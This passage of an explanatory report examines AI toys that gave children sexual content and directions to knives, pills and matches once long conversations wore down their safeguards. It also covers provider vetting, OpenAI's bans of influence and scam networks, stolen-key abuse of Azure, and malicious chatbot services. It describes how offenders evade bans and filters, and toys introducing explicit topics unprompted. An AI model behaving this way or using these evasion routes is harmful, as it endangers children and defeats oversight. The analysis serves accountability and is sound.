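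The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy, and parental controls. To test content, they asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics early in some conversations and kept talking for ten minutes to an hour in others. They set the age to 5 on every toy that had an age setting, which Kumma did not.

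| Toy | Price | Age range from the maker | Household dangers | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear (FoloToy) | $99 | none | Gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |
| Grok, a plush rocket (Curio) | $99 | 3–12 | Gave a likely place for plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a robot with a screen (Miko) | $199 | 5–10 | Gave likely places for matches and plastic bags | Kept almost nothing in memory from one question to the next |

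Curio's rocket has no connection with the AI model Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or refer the user to an adult. Kumma usually gave a little information before changing the subject. Large differences appeared only when the researchers continued the conversation, so a five-minute test of each toy would have missed them.

### How the conversations turned sexual

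The researchers brought up sex first. In one conversation they began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term and, when they asked for more, listed several practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, lasting up to an hour, they introduced several sexual topics and asked about them more persistently. Kumma's answers became more graphic and brought in subjects the researchers had not mentioned, including role-play between a teacher and a student.

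Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, so their test can't measure how often a child would hear this material. It does show that the bear had no reliable stopping point. The new subjects the bear introduced are more worrying than its answers to direct questions, because a child who had picked up one adult word could hear more without knowing what to ask next.

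OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness three months earlier, in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Miko 3 largely avoided the problem by treating each question almost as a new conversation, which also made it less engaging. Curio's Grok also stayed within its limits in long conversations. The researchers could not establish which model Grok used, but Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If Grok was running on an OpenAI model, the contrast with Kumma suggests that the toy company's own protections made much of the difference.

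### Which model gave which answer

Kumma's owner can choose the model on a web page. Murray and colleagues used the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, when they asked about sexual topics and where to find household dangers. The bear's step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, one of the most widely repeated details of the case, came from Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral.

Later coverage often confuses which model gave which answers. Futurism's *Is an AI-Powered Toy Terrorizing Your Child?* recounts the match instructions but names only GPT-4o. An earlier article from the same outlet makes the opposite mistake and attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral. OpenAI could not have prevented an answer from another company's model. But FoloToy was responsible for the bear whichever model it ran, and the company's protections failed with both.

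Some reports have linked the bear to Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG's first-hand account establishes that the bear used GPT-4o and Mistral Large during the November 2025 tests. A later switch to Coze would be consistent with that account, but the evidence for the later period is much weaker.

### The suspension and the relaunch

OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November 2025, after PIRG reported the bear's answers, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and announced a safety audit of its whole range.

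Sales resumed before the end of the month. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy said it had spent a "full week" on review and testing, strengthened its content moderation, and introduced new safety rules through its cloud system. When Landymore opened the page for choosing Kumma's model, the options included GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released that month.

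According to the article's headline, OpenAI had restored access. In the text, however, Landymore writes that neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension, and that he could not find out which model the bear used by default.

In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore considers several explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy's claim may be false. The company may have opened a new account under another name, or it may use one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published, in which case the GPT-5.1 label would still be wrong. FoloToy could also have bought access through an intermediary. Opening a new account would clearly evade enforcement, but nobody has shown that FoloToy did so.

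| Date | Model behind Kumma | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG's tests, published November 2025 | GPT-4o by default; Mistral Large for the match instructions | PIRG's own tests |
| After the relaunch in late November 2025 | GPT-5.1 on the menu; default unknown | A reporter's look at the menu |
| March 2026 | FoloToy claimed GPT-5.1; OpenAI said it had revoked access | Conflicting statements from the two companies |

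It is therefore well established that FoloToy resumed sales, but not that OpenAI let it return.

Before the report came out, OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity on its services for violations. Some of PIRG's conversations with the bear were explicit enough for this monitoring to flag, but the suspension came only after PIRG's report. Either the monitoring missed those conversations, or it flagged them and OpenAI did not act in time.

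### The same failure in other toys

In December 2025, PIRG reported similar answers from another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Futurism, which describes the bunny as running on GPT-4o, reported that some of those conversations had begun with innocent subjects such as children's television. Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review.

PIRG tested the bunny again in 2026, along with six other toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that it again gave sexually explicit answers, as did a $120 stuffed animal called the GoLabs AI Panda. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told the Californian television station KERO that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40 (*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). She said both toys at first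 answered as if to a child but lost that context as the conversation went on.

The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. An older sibling could therefore weaken the safeguards one evening and leave the toy in that state for a younger child. Limiting the length of each session would not be enough for a toy that remembers earlier conversations.

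Kumma did much better than the year before, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. This is good evidence that a developer can fix such a product, though it is unclear how FoloToy did it. The company credits its own moderation and safety rules. Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from the change of model. If OpenAI is right that FoloToy has had no access since the suspension, newer OpenAI models can't be the reason.

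The repair was also incomplete. All seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, as a PIRG associate says in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, and two gave instructions for lighting a match. These answers are harder to judge than the sexual ones, because an adult who tells a child where the knives are has not necessarily done anything wrong. Some of Kumma's answers in 2025 included advice to ask an adult for help, but a toy cannot detect whether an adult is in the room.

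Two of the seven toys PIRG tested gave sexually explicit answers in long conversations, but the sample is too small to show much about how common this is among AI toys. Even if PIRG had picked the seven at random, which it didn't, the result would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The market is much larger than any of these samples. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone, and Daily Voice reports that campaigners found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site.

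A toy that refuses to answer a question once may answer it later. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* describes how the Atlanta television station asked the Alilo bunny where to find matches. The toy refused the first time, but on another occasion it suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain more about how matches work. A few good answers are therefore weak evidence that a toy is safe. If a toy gave a bad answer to one in ten such questions, a tester who asked three times would still have a 73% chance of seeing no problem.

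After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the listings for the toys it had criticised. A retailer can remove a listing without knowing which model the toy uses. Removal stops new sales even if the maker switches to another model provider, but it doesn't affect toys that families already own.

### Common Sense Media's figure of 27%

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested three toys around the same time as PIRG's first reports. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), last updated on 14 January, covers Miko 3, Curio's plush toy Grem, and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu, but not Kumma. The researchers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked the toys some fixed questions and also talked to them more freely, as in ordinary play. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children.

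This is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with PIRG's count of toys that failed. It also covers more kinds of problem, because besides self-harm, drugs and mature topics, Common Sense Media counted risky advice, unsafe role-play and what it calls inappropriate boundaries. That last group probably includes answers that encourage a child to treat the toy as a close friend. For example, when a tester told Miko 3 they had a crush on it, the robot played along and described holding hands as a nice way to show friendship. Many parents would dislike this, but it is a very different failure from Kumma's.

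The most useful examples are the ones where nobody raised a forbidden subject. A tester using an account for an eight-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Its suggestions included a roof and a window, along with a reminder to be safe. PIRG had found Miko 3 fairly guarded when asked directly about knives, drugs and sex. The two results are compatible because a filter for dangerous subjects may not flag a conversation about jumping.

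After a series of statements about self-harm from another eight-year-old's account, Bondu responded appropriately and alerted the parent. In the next exchange, however, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and sent no alert.

Common Sense Media compares its 27% with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. This doesn't follow, because the 27% is a share of answers given to researchers who were looking for problems, while the 4% is a share of parents. In ordinary play, a child may ask mostly about harmless subjects such as dinosaurs. Parents also miss much of what the toys say, and 33% of them were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate. The true rate in ordinary play could be well below 27% and still be too high for a young child's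 toy.

Neither organisation is neutral. PIRG campaigns for stricter rules. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though it still rated the toys an "unacceptable" risk. Their published transcripts are more persuasive than their overall ratings, because readers can judge the toys' answers for themselves.

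### Signing up to build a children's bear

In *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, published in March 2026, PIRG investigated what providers know about the companies that use their models, which the toy tests do not show. Its testers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Landymore, the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

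PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear for children, each in under 15 minutes. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. So Anthropic's question did not prevent the testers from building the bear, but it could still help the company identify which developers to watch. Cross told Landymore that if she were a provider, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they intended to make a product for children.

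The testers did not bypass any restriction at OpenAI, because its rules allow developers to make products for children. The 15-minute build time is also unsurprising, since such a chatbot needs little more than a system prompt. The Google test is more informative because Google forbids the use of its Gemini models in products for minors. PIRG still got through Google's sign-up without being asked a substantive question and built the bear, so at this stage Google's ban had no more effect than OpenAI's permissive rule.

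One application per provider can show that an unvetted developer was able to get access at the time, but not what would have happened later. A provider might notice a real toy once thousands of children were talking to it, or ask questions when the developer's bills grew. The test also doesn't measure how many toy companies would fail a proper check, and most of them might pass.

PIRG also searched online shops and found more than 20 toys that sellers linked to OpenAI's models, as Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports, and at least five that sellers claimed used Gemini. These numbers could be too high, because advertising ChatGPT helps sell a toy even if the claim is false, or too low, because some companies don't advertise the model they use. Curio, for example, mentions OpenAI only in the small print of its privacy policy.

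Miko's robots show how hard it is to check such claims. In 2025 the company stated on its website that the Miko Mini ran on "GPT", and Google implied in a case study that Gemini helped provide the safeguards in Miko's products. Miko's engineers later told WSB-TV that the Mini uses a model designed from scratch. The company may have changed its model in the meantime, or different parts of the robot may use different ones. Buyers have no way to tell, and may not know which provider to complain to if a toy gives a dangerous answer.

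### Different age rules for users and developers

Most providers in PIRG's study bar young children from their own chatbots but do not seem to apply the same limit to products that other companies build. The table combines the rules and results reported by Landymore, NBC News, and *‘Not for Kids’*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender.

| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Developers' products for children | Questions at sign-up | PIRG built a bear |
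|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, but the developer must keep minors safe | None of substance | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Its own age limit seems not to apply | Asked about intended use and minors | Yes |
| Google | no figure | Forbidden for users under 18 | None of substance | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | Its own age limit seems not to apply | None of substance | No |
| xAI | 13 | Its own age limit seems not to apply | None of substance | No |

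Having two rules can reasonably be defended, because ChatGPT has to answer every kind of question from adults, while a toy company can restrict its product to stories and games, add stricter filters and involve the parents. Curio's rocket and the improved Kumma suggest that this can work, at least for sexual content. Extending OpenAI's own age limit to every product would also rule out a carefully designed reading tutor for ten-year-olds.

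The exception is weak because nobody checks whether the developer has added the protections that justify it. PIRG could not establish whether toy companies have to use OpenAI's moderation tools, or whether they do. Cross objects that the providers are leaving children's safety to "unvetted third parties". Her point about vetting is strong, but her objection would be weaker if providers tested children's products themselves before launch, even if toy companies still designed the protections.

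OpenAI confirmed to PIRG in 2025 that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it permits toys that three-year-olds talk to. OpenAI may regard the toy company as the user in such cases, which would make the two positions formally consistent, though the child would still receive the answers.

In its reply to the March study, OpenAI said that minors "deserve strong protections", that its rules apply to every developer using the API, and that it takes action against those who break them. It also said that it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. All of these measures take effect after a developer has started using the API. OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why it doesn't ask new developers whether they are making something for children, which would take very little effort.

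OpenAI would not automatically solve the problem by making its own version for young people. Common Sense Media has also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens. KSL reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play as intended, but that alerts meant to tell parents about a child at risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder did not work properly. OpenAI disputes this and says that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI can correct any faults in its own product directly, but it depends on the toy company to correct a toy, unless it cuts off the company's access altogether.

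OpenAI revised its usage policy in November 2026, but the gap appears to remain because the new approval requirement would probably not cover an ordinary talking toy. That month, Cross was still calling on AI companies to vet developers who put their models into toys.

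## What enforcement records and illicit markets show

Other developers had lost access to OpenAI's models because of a chatbot before FoloToy did. These suspensions are evidence of how people use the models outside tests, as are lawsuits, studies of underground sellers and OpenAI's reports on banned accounts. But the people who compile these records choose which cases to include, so the records are better evidence of how offenders work than of how many there are.

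### Project December

In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer built Project December, a website where people could chat with characters that ran on GPT-3. He designed one of them, Samantha, to be warm and curious. Users could also design their own, and NDTV reported that one man created a close imitation of his dead fiancée.

The following year, OpenAI told Rohrer by email that the service departed from its guidelines in "numerous ways". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, the company would let him continue only if he stopped users from building their own chatbots, filtered out sensitive topics, and monitored conversations for toxic language. Rohrer refused to add the monitoring tool, and OpenAI withdrew his access. Futurism reported that on 1 September 2021 he posted that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email. NDTV writes that OpenAI learned about the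 project but does not say whether the company's own monitoring had found it.

The guidelines concerned what kind of product Rohrer had built, so OpenAI didn't need to show that any conversation had harmed anyone. One of OpenAI's conditions was that Rohrer stop letting the public design chatbots, yet in November 2023 OpenAI invited the public to do so. The important difference is probably that OpenAI can monitor what happens in its own chat window, whereas Rohrer would not monitor his users.

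### Dean.Bot

In January 2024 the super PAC We Deserve Better hired the start-up Delphi to make a voice chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC is an American political group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but may not coordinate with the campaign. The investor Bill Ackman had given We Deserve Better $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. Voters could talk to the chatbot in real time on a website, where a disclaimer identified it as an AI tool.

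OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days, on the Friday before the New Hampshire primary. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it cited its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating someone without their consent. The disclaimer didn't help Delphi, because OpenAI bans even honest campaigning and requires the person's consent for impersonation.

OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had "knowingly" broken its rules. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed the bot (NY1, 2024). Delphi's account is plausible because it openly put the chatbot on a public website under the candidate's name, but nobody outside the two companies can tell which account is right.

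OpenAI acted in response to a Washington Post story about the super PAC, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. The story linked the group to Ackman and to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the company had an unusually strong reason to act quickly. It was less thorough elsewhere, and political chatbots were still in the GPT Store two months later.

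Delphi took the bot down. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. OpenAI could enforce its rule on its own models but could not stop people from using other models to put a chatbot of the candidate online.

### The accounts OpenAI chooses to report

OpenAI began publishing reports on banned accounts in February 2024. By the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it had reported on more than 40 networks, or about two a month. A network is a group of accounts that seem to belong to the same operation.

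The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases. Five were covert influence operations, in which people hide their identity to sway public opinion. Two involved hacking, one was a scam, and one was a scheme to get remote jobs with fake CVs. The tenth combined propaganda with attempts to gain the trust of people in the United States and Europe. OpenAI thought four of the ten probably came from China.

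Influence operations were also the largest group in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), with four of the seven cases. Two others were scams. In the last case, users who were probably in China drafted emails offering paid consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI considered this a possible attempt by a foreign intelligence service to recruit them.

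These proportions cover only the cases OpenAI chose to publish, so they are not a survey of misuse. OpenAI does not give the number of accounts it investigated or a total that could be used to calculate a rate. For its report of 8 October 2026, it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

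Most of OpenAI's enforcement evidently never appears in a case study. In another publication, on 20 November 2026, the company said that every week it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in attempts to copy its models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Such attempts are only one kind of violation. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 networks, since a network can include many accounts.

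OpenAI also has an interest in which cases it publicises. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to fake accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. OpenAI, which depends on data centres, still devoted a whole report to them. The evidence may be sound, but a neutral investigator might have chosen a more consequential case.

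### A scam with its own chatbot

Nearly all the published cases involve people using ordinary ChatGPT. One exception, in the February 2026 report, is especially relevant to customised chatbots because OpenAI banned an API customer along with a group of ChatGPT accounts. The operation very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia.

The scammers advertised a fictitious dating agency on social media. The advertisements led men to a chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist, which then sent them to the messaging service Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT and automated replies from the API continued the conversation. A supposed mentor eventually pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT to keep accounts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and estimate how much they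 could take from each victim in a final payment.

A reviewer who read only this chatbot's replies might have taken it for one of the virtual girlfriends in the GPT Store. It was part of a fraud because of what happened after the chat. A model with access only to its own conversation may therefore have little basis for refusing.

OpenAI writes that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers themselves typed. This indicated that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and many of those targets may never have paid.

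It is also unclear why API customers are so rare in these reports. Criminals may find ChatGPT more convenient. OpenAI may also find it harder to recognise a scam behind an API product, because it sees the messages sent to the model but not the advertisement or the payment page.

### How OpenAI found them

Other companies supplied some of the leads. Information from Meta led OpenAI to an account, probably from Russia, that wrote articles about African politics. A lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, exposed another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). These companies can see parts of an operation that OpenAI can't, such as the messages that reach victims.

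OpenAI also uses its own AI tools to help investigators. It looks for patterns across an account's activity because single requests are often ambiguous. For example, a request to translate a friendly message could come from a scammer or a hotel. OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of threat activity is ambiguous in this way.

Offenders often made investigators' work easier by using ChatGPT for office work. One Chinese operation had it draft performance reviews that described how the operation ran. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to polish status reports about harassing dissidents. The Russian accounts in the October 2026 report used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told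 the broadcaster that this "helped get them caught".

The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless offenders. An operation that used ChatGPT only to translate short messages, and kept its plans elsewhere, would give OpenAI much less evidence.

Some of these operations also lasted a long time. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that an Iranian network had placed under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been running for more than a year when OpenAI announced the ban.

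Some banned users try to return. OpenAI believes that the people behind "High Five", a campaign of comments about Philippine politics linked to a marketing company, tried several times to return after it banned their first accounts. Both 2025 editions include an operation that OpenAI had disrupted before. Users can also get around its location rules. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but both groups in the June 2026 report used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get access.

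### Whether the models gave offenders anything new

In October 2025 OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given hackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly asked for things that looked harmless in isolation. According to OpenAI, they could have found the same information in public sources.

This is a demanding test of whether a model helped, because a tool can save a criminal weeks of work without providing anything unavailable elsewhere. OpenAI says that one group of hackers mainly wanted speed and fluent phishing messages in several languages. In the scam cases, translation was one of the main uses. A fraudster in Cambodia could have hired a translator, but ChatGPT is cheaper and available at any hour. The conclusion also comes from OpenAI, which is assessing its own models, and it predates the release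 of GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who is now prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead without its help. Later that month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers.

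The safeguard worked in that OpenAI's model did not plan the campaign, but the campaign took place anyway. It had little visible effect. The most popular cartoon OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. It's impossible to tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more successful.

OpenAI rates the effect of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6. The table gives its ratings for seven cases.

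| Operation | Report | Rating | Widest reach that OpenAI identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about data centres and tariffs, from China | June 2026 | 1 | Little or no engagement on X |
| "High Five", from the Philippines | June 2025 | 2 | Thousands of comments, most without a single reaction |
| "Sneer Review", from China | June 2025 | Low 3, if the engagement was real | Two TikTok videos with 25,000 likes in total |
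| "Fish Food", from Russia | February 2026 | High 3 | One post on X with more than 150,000 views |
| "Trolling Stone", from several countries | February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on regional news sites in Argentina |
| "No Bell", from Russia | February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| A false think-tank and other fronts, from Russia | October 2026 | 5 | Public comments by politicians |

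A post's reach seems to have depended more on who published it than on its text. In "Fish Food", one request to ChatGPT produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. The posts were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

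The Russian operation with the highest rating also relied mainly on older methods. Its operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. Using AI to make some false material was a small part of the operators' work.

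The same case is a reason to distrust offenders' accounts of their success. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could claim credit for, even if they were not involved. OpenAI could check some claims against news reports and public posts, but it could not do so for most of the money that scammers said they had made.

Counting only offenders would also give a lopsided picture of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that people use it to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. The company must have estimated both uses to calculate this ratio, but readers can't work out how common scams are from the ratio alone.

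### Storm-2139 and stolen access

A developer who breaks the rules can lose their account, but Microsoft alleged in a lawsuit filed in December 2024 that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used other people's accounts. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service, part of its cloud platform. Customers identify themselves with secret keys, and anyone who obtains a key can send requests in the customer's name.

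Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using stolen keys, according to TechTarget. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members of a cybercrime group had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. CyberScoop reports that they allegedly sold access to the accounts to people overseas, and that the accounts were used to produce thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's complaint also alleges that the group circumvented technical restrictions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

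Microsoft first sued ten people, whose names it didn't know, in a federal court in Virginia. After the court unsealed the suit in January 2025, Microsoft's lawyers received emails in which suspected members of the group blamed one another. In an amended complaint made public on 27 February, Microsoft named four people it accuses of developing the tools: Ricky Yuen, from Hong Kong; Phát Phùng Tấn, from Vietnam; Alan Krysiak, from Britain; and Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, according to The Record.

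The case was then still at an early stage, and the complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings. Microsoft may have trouble enforcing a judgment against defendants in four jurisdictions, particularly Iran. But even before any judgment, publicity about the suit seems to have turned some members of the group against each other.

If Microsoft's account is right, stricter checks on new developers would not have prevented this, because the stolen keys belonged to existing customers. Suspending those customers would have punished the victims of the theft. Prevention depended on customers keeping their keys secret and on Microsoft noticing when an account's use changed.

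Microsoft left the images and the requests that produced them out of its filings to avoid spreading them further. That was sensible, but it means outsiders can't use the filings to judge how well the image model's safeguards worked. The case is much stronger evidence about stolen accounts than about jailbreaks.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers offer criminals a finished chatbot, so buyers don't need their own access to a model. *Malla* (2024), which Lin and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference, examined this trade. "Malla" is the researchers' name for a malicious service built on a language model. Such services write harmful code, phishing emails and fraudulent web pages.

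Illicit chatbot sellers operate much like legal ones. They either misuse a public API, such as OpenAI's, or run an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals. They then advertise the service and take payment through an online shop. Buyers use it through a chat window or the seller's own API.

Whether OpenAI can interrupt a seller's service depends on which model the seller uses. If the service runs on OpenAI's API, all the buyers' requests pass through the seller's account, so closing that account would interrupt the service for everyone, at least until the seller found a replacement. OpenAI might still never learn who the buyers were. OpenAI has no account to close if the service runs on an uncensored model elsewhere. An advertisement for a criminal version of ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that anyone has bypassed OpenAI's safeguards, unless someone establishes which model the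 service uses.

Lin and colleagues' study is out of date, because both the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since 2024. OpenAI's reports give only indirect clues about whether sellers have moved to other models. In October 2025 the company said that offenders increasingly used several models. One group that used ChatGPT for phishing also asked it about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, and whoever wrote the articles about African politics apparently used Google's Gemini for images. OpenAI also linked people it had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed.

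But some offenders still use OpenAI's services. The two Chinese groups in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT despite the location block, even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why. None of these groups sold chatbots to others, so their choices are weak evidence of which providers sellers would choose. A seller who needs a service to keep running has more reason than an occasional user to avoid a provider that closes accounts.

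Sellers could also use models copied through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. According to OKDiario, OpenAI warns that such a copy may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards, and could then help with cyberattacks when the original would refuse. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of some distillation attempts, though it competes with both firms.

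OpenAI says it has made its models harder to copy. In an internal test, one kind of attack recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54% of the time. The rate was 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The test measured only attempts to extract this reasoning, but a copier can also learn from ordinary answers.

### What nobody has counted

If someone sells a chatbot that writes phishing emails, the provider might see thousands of polite messages about unpaid invoices without knowing whether they go to customers or victims. A researcher who finds the advertisement learns the price and what the seller promises, but usually not how many people paid or whether the product worked. The case reaches court only if a company can identify someone to sue and thinks a lawsuit is worth the expense. A GPT that writes school essays is unlikely to lead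 to a lawsuit like Microsoft's, which involved celebrity images and stolen keys.

People who fail are even harder to count. Someone who gives up after a refusal does not buy a service, appear in a lawsuit or attract the interest of OpenAI's investigators. Omitting these failures can make the restrictions look weaker than they are, although omitting offenders who were never caught can make them look stronger.

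OpenAI could provide a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of active developer accounts and publishing the result. If reviewers checked 3,000 accounts and found no serious violations, the rate would probably be below about 0.1%, provided they could recognise violations.

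## Where control can be placed, and who is responsible in law

OpenAI can act against chatbot misuse at several points, from the developer's sign-up to the closing of the account. Which point matters depends on what went wrong. Checking a developer's identity, for example, can't stop a model from giving a forbidden answer.

### From sign-up to suspension

Identity checks mainly help against developers who try to evade enforcement, because someone who has had to prove their name can't easily return under another one. They do little about forbidden products, which a verified developer can build as easily as anyone else. OpenAI now rejects any public plugin whose publisher has not verified a personal or business name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. It asks much less of API customers, as PIRG's sign-up test showed. The check probably takes most honest developers only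 a few minutes, though it can go wrong. An October 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum is about a form that asked for a verified identity from someone who had already verified theirs. The check is a bigger burden for people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as the maker of a chatbot about leaving an abusive partner.

Review before publication is the main defence against forbidden products. A reviewer can also find forbidden answers, but only by questioning the chatbot. OpenAI reviews the plugins that developers want to list in its public directory, and its *Plugin guidelines* apply to all of them, including those that contain only instructions. OpenAI has no comparable review for ordinary API products. For honest developers, the main burden is the wait, since OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a review will take and refuses requests to hurry one. Developers whose projects store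 data in the EU must also set up a project elsewhere before they can submit a plugin that uses an outside server.

Safeguards in the model against forbidden answers apply at once to every product that uses it, including API products that nobody at OpenAI has looked at. Stricter filters also block legitimate requests from developers whose subject resembles a dangerous one, such as computer security. OpenAI trains all its models to refuse some requests and has added further safeguards against hacking.

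Monitoring traffic can, in principle, reveal all three kinds of bypassing. A stream of near-identical love letters suggests a forbidden product, a single reply may be a forbidden answer, and a new account that sends a banned developer's old system prompt suggests evasion. Monitoring is also the only control that covers an API product throughout its life. However, it reduces privacy. A law firm that builds on the API has to accept that OpenAI's programs, and sometimes its staff, may look at what the firm's clients write. OpenAI says it monitors activity and runs classifiers, but it suspended the maker of the Kumma bear only after PIRG reported the bear's answers.

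Repeated audits are necessary because a chatbot can change after it passes a review. The developer may edit it, the outside service may start returning something different, or OpenAI may replace the model. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans the servers of published plugins every day. If a developer changes a tool, the old description stays live until the new one passes, so the developer may have to support an outdated version in the meantime. The scans cover tool descriptions, so they would probably miss a plugin whose conversations had become worse.

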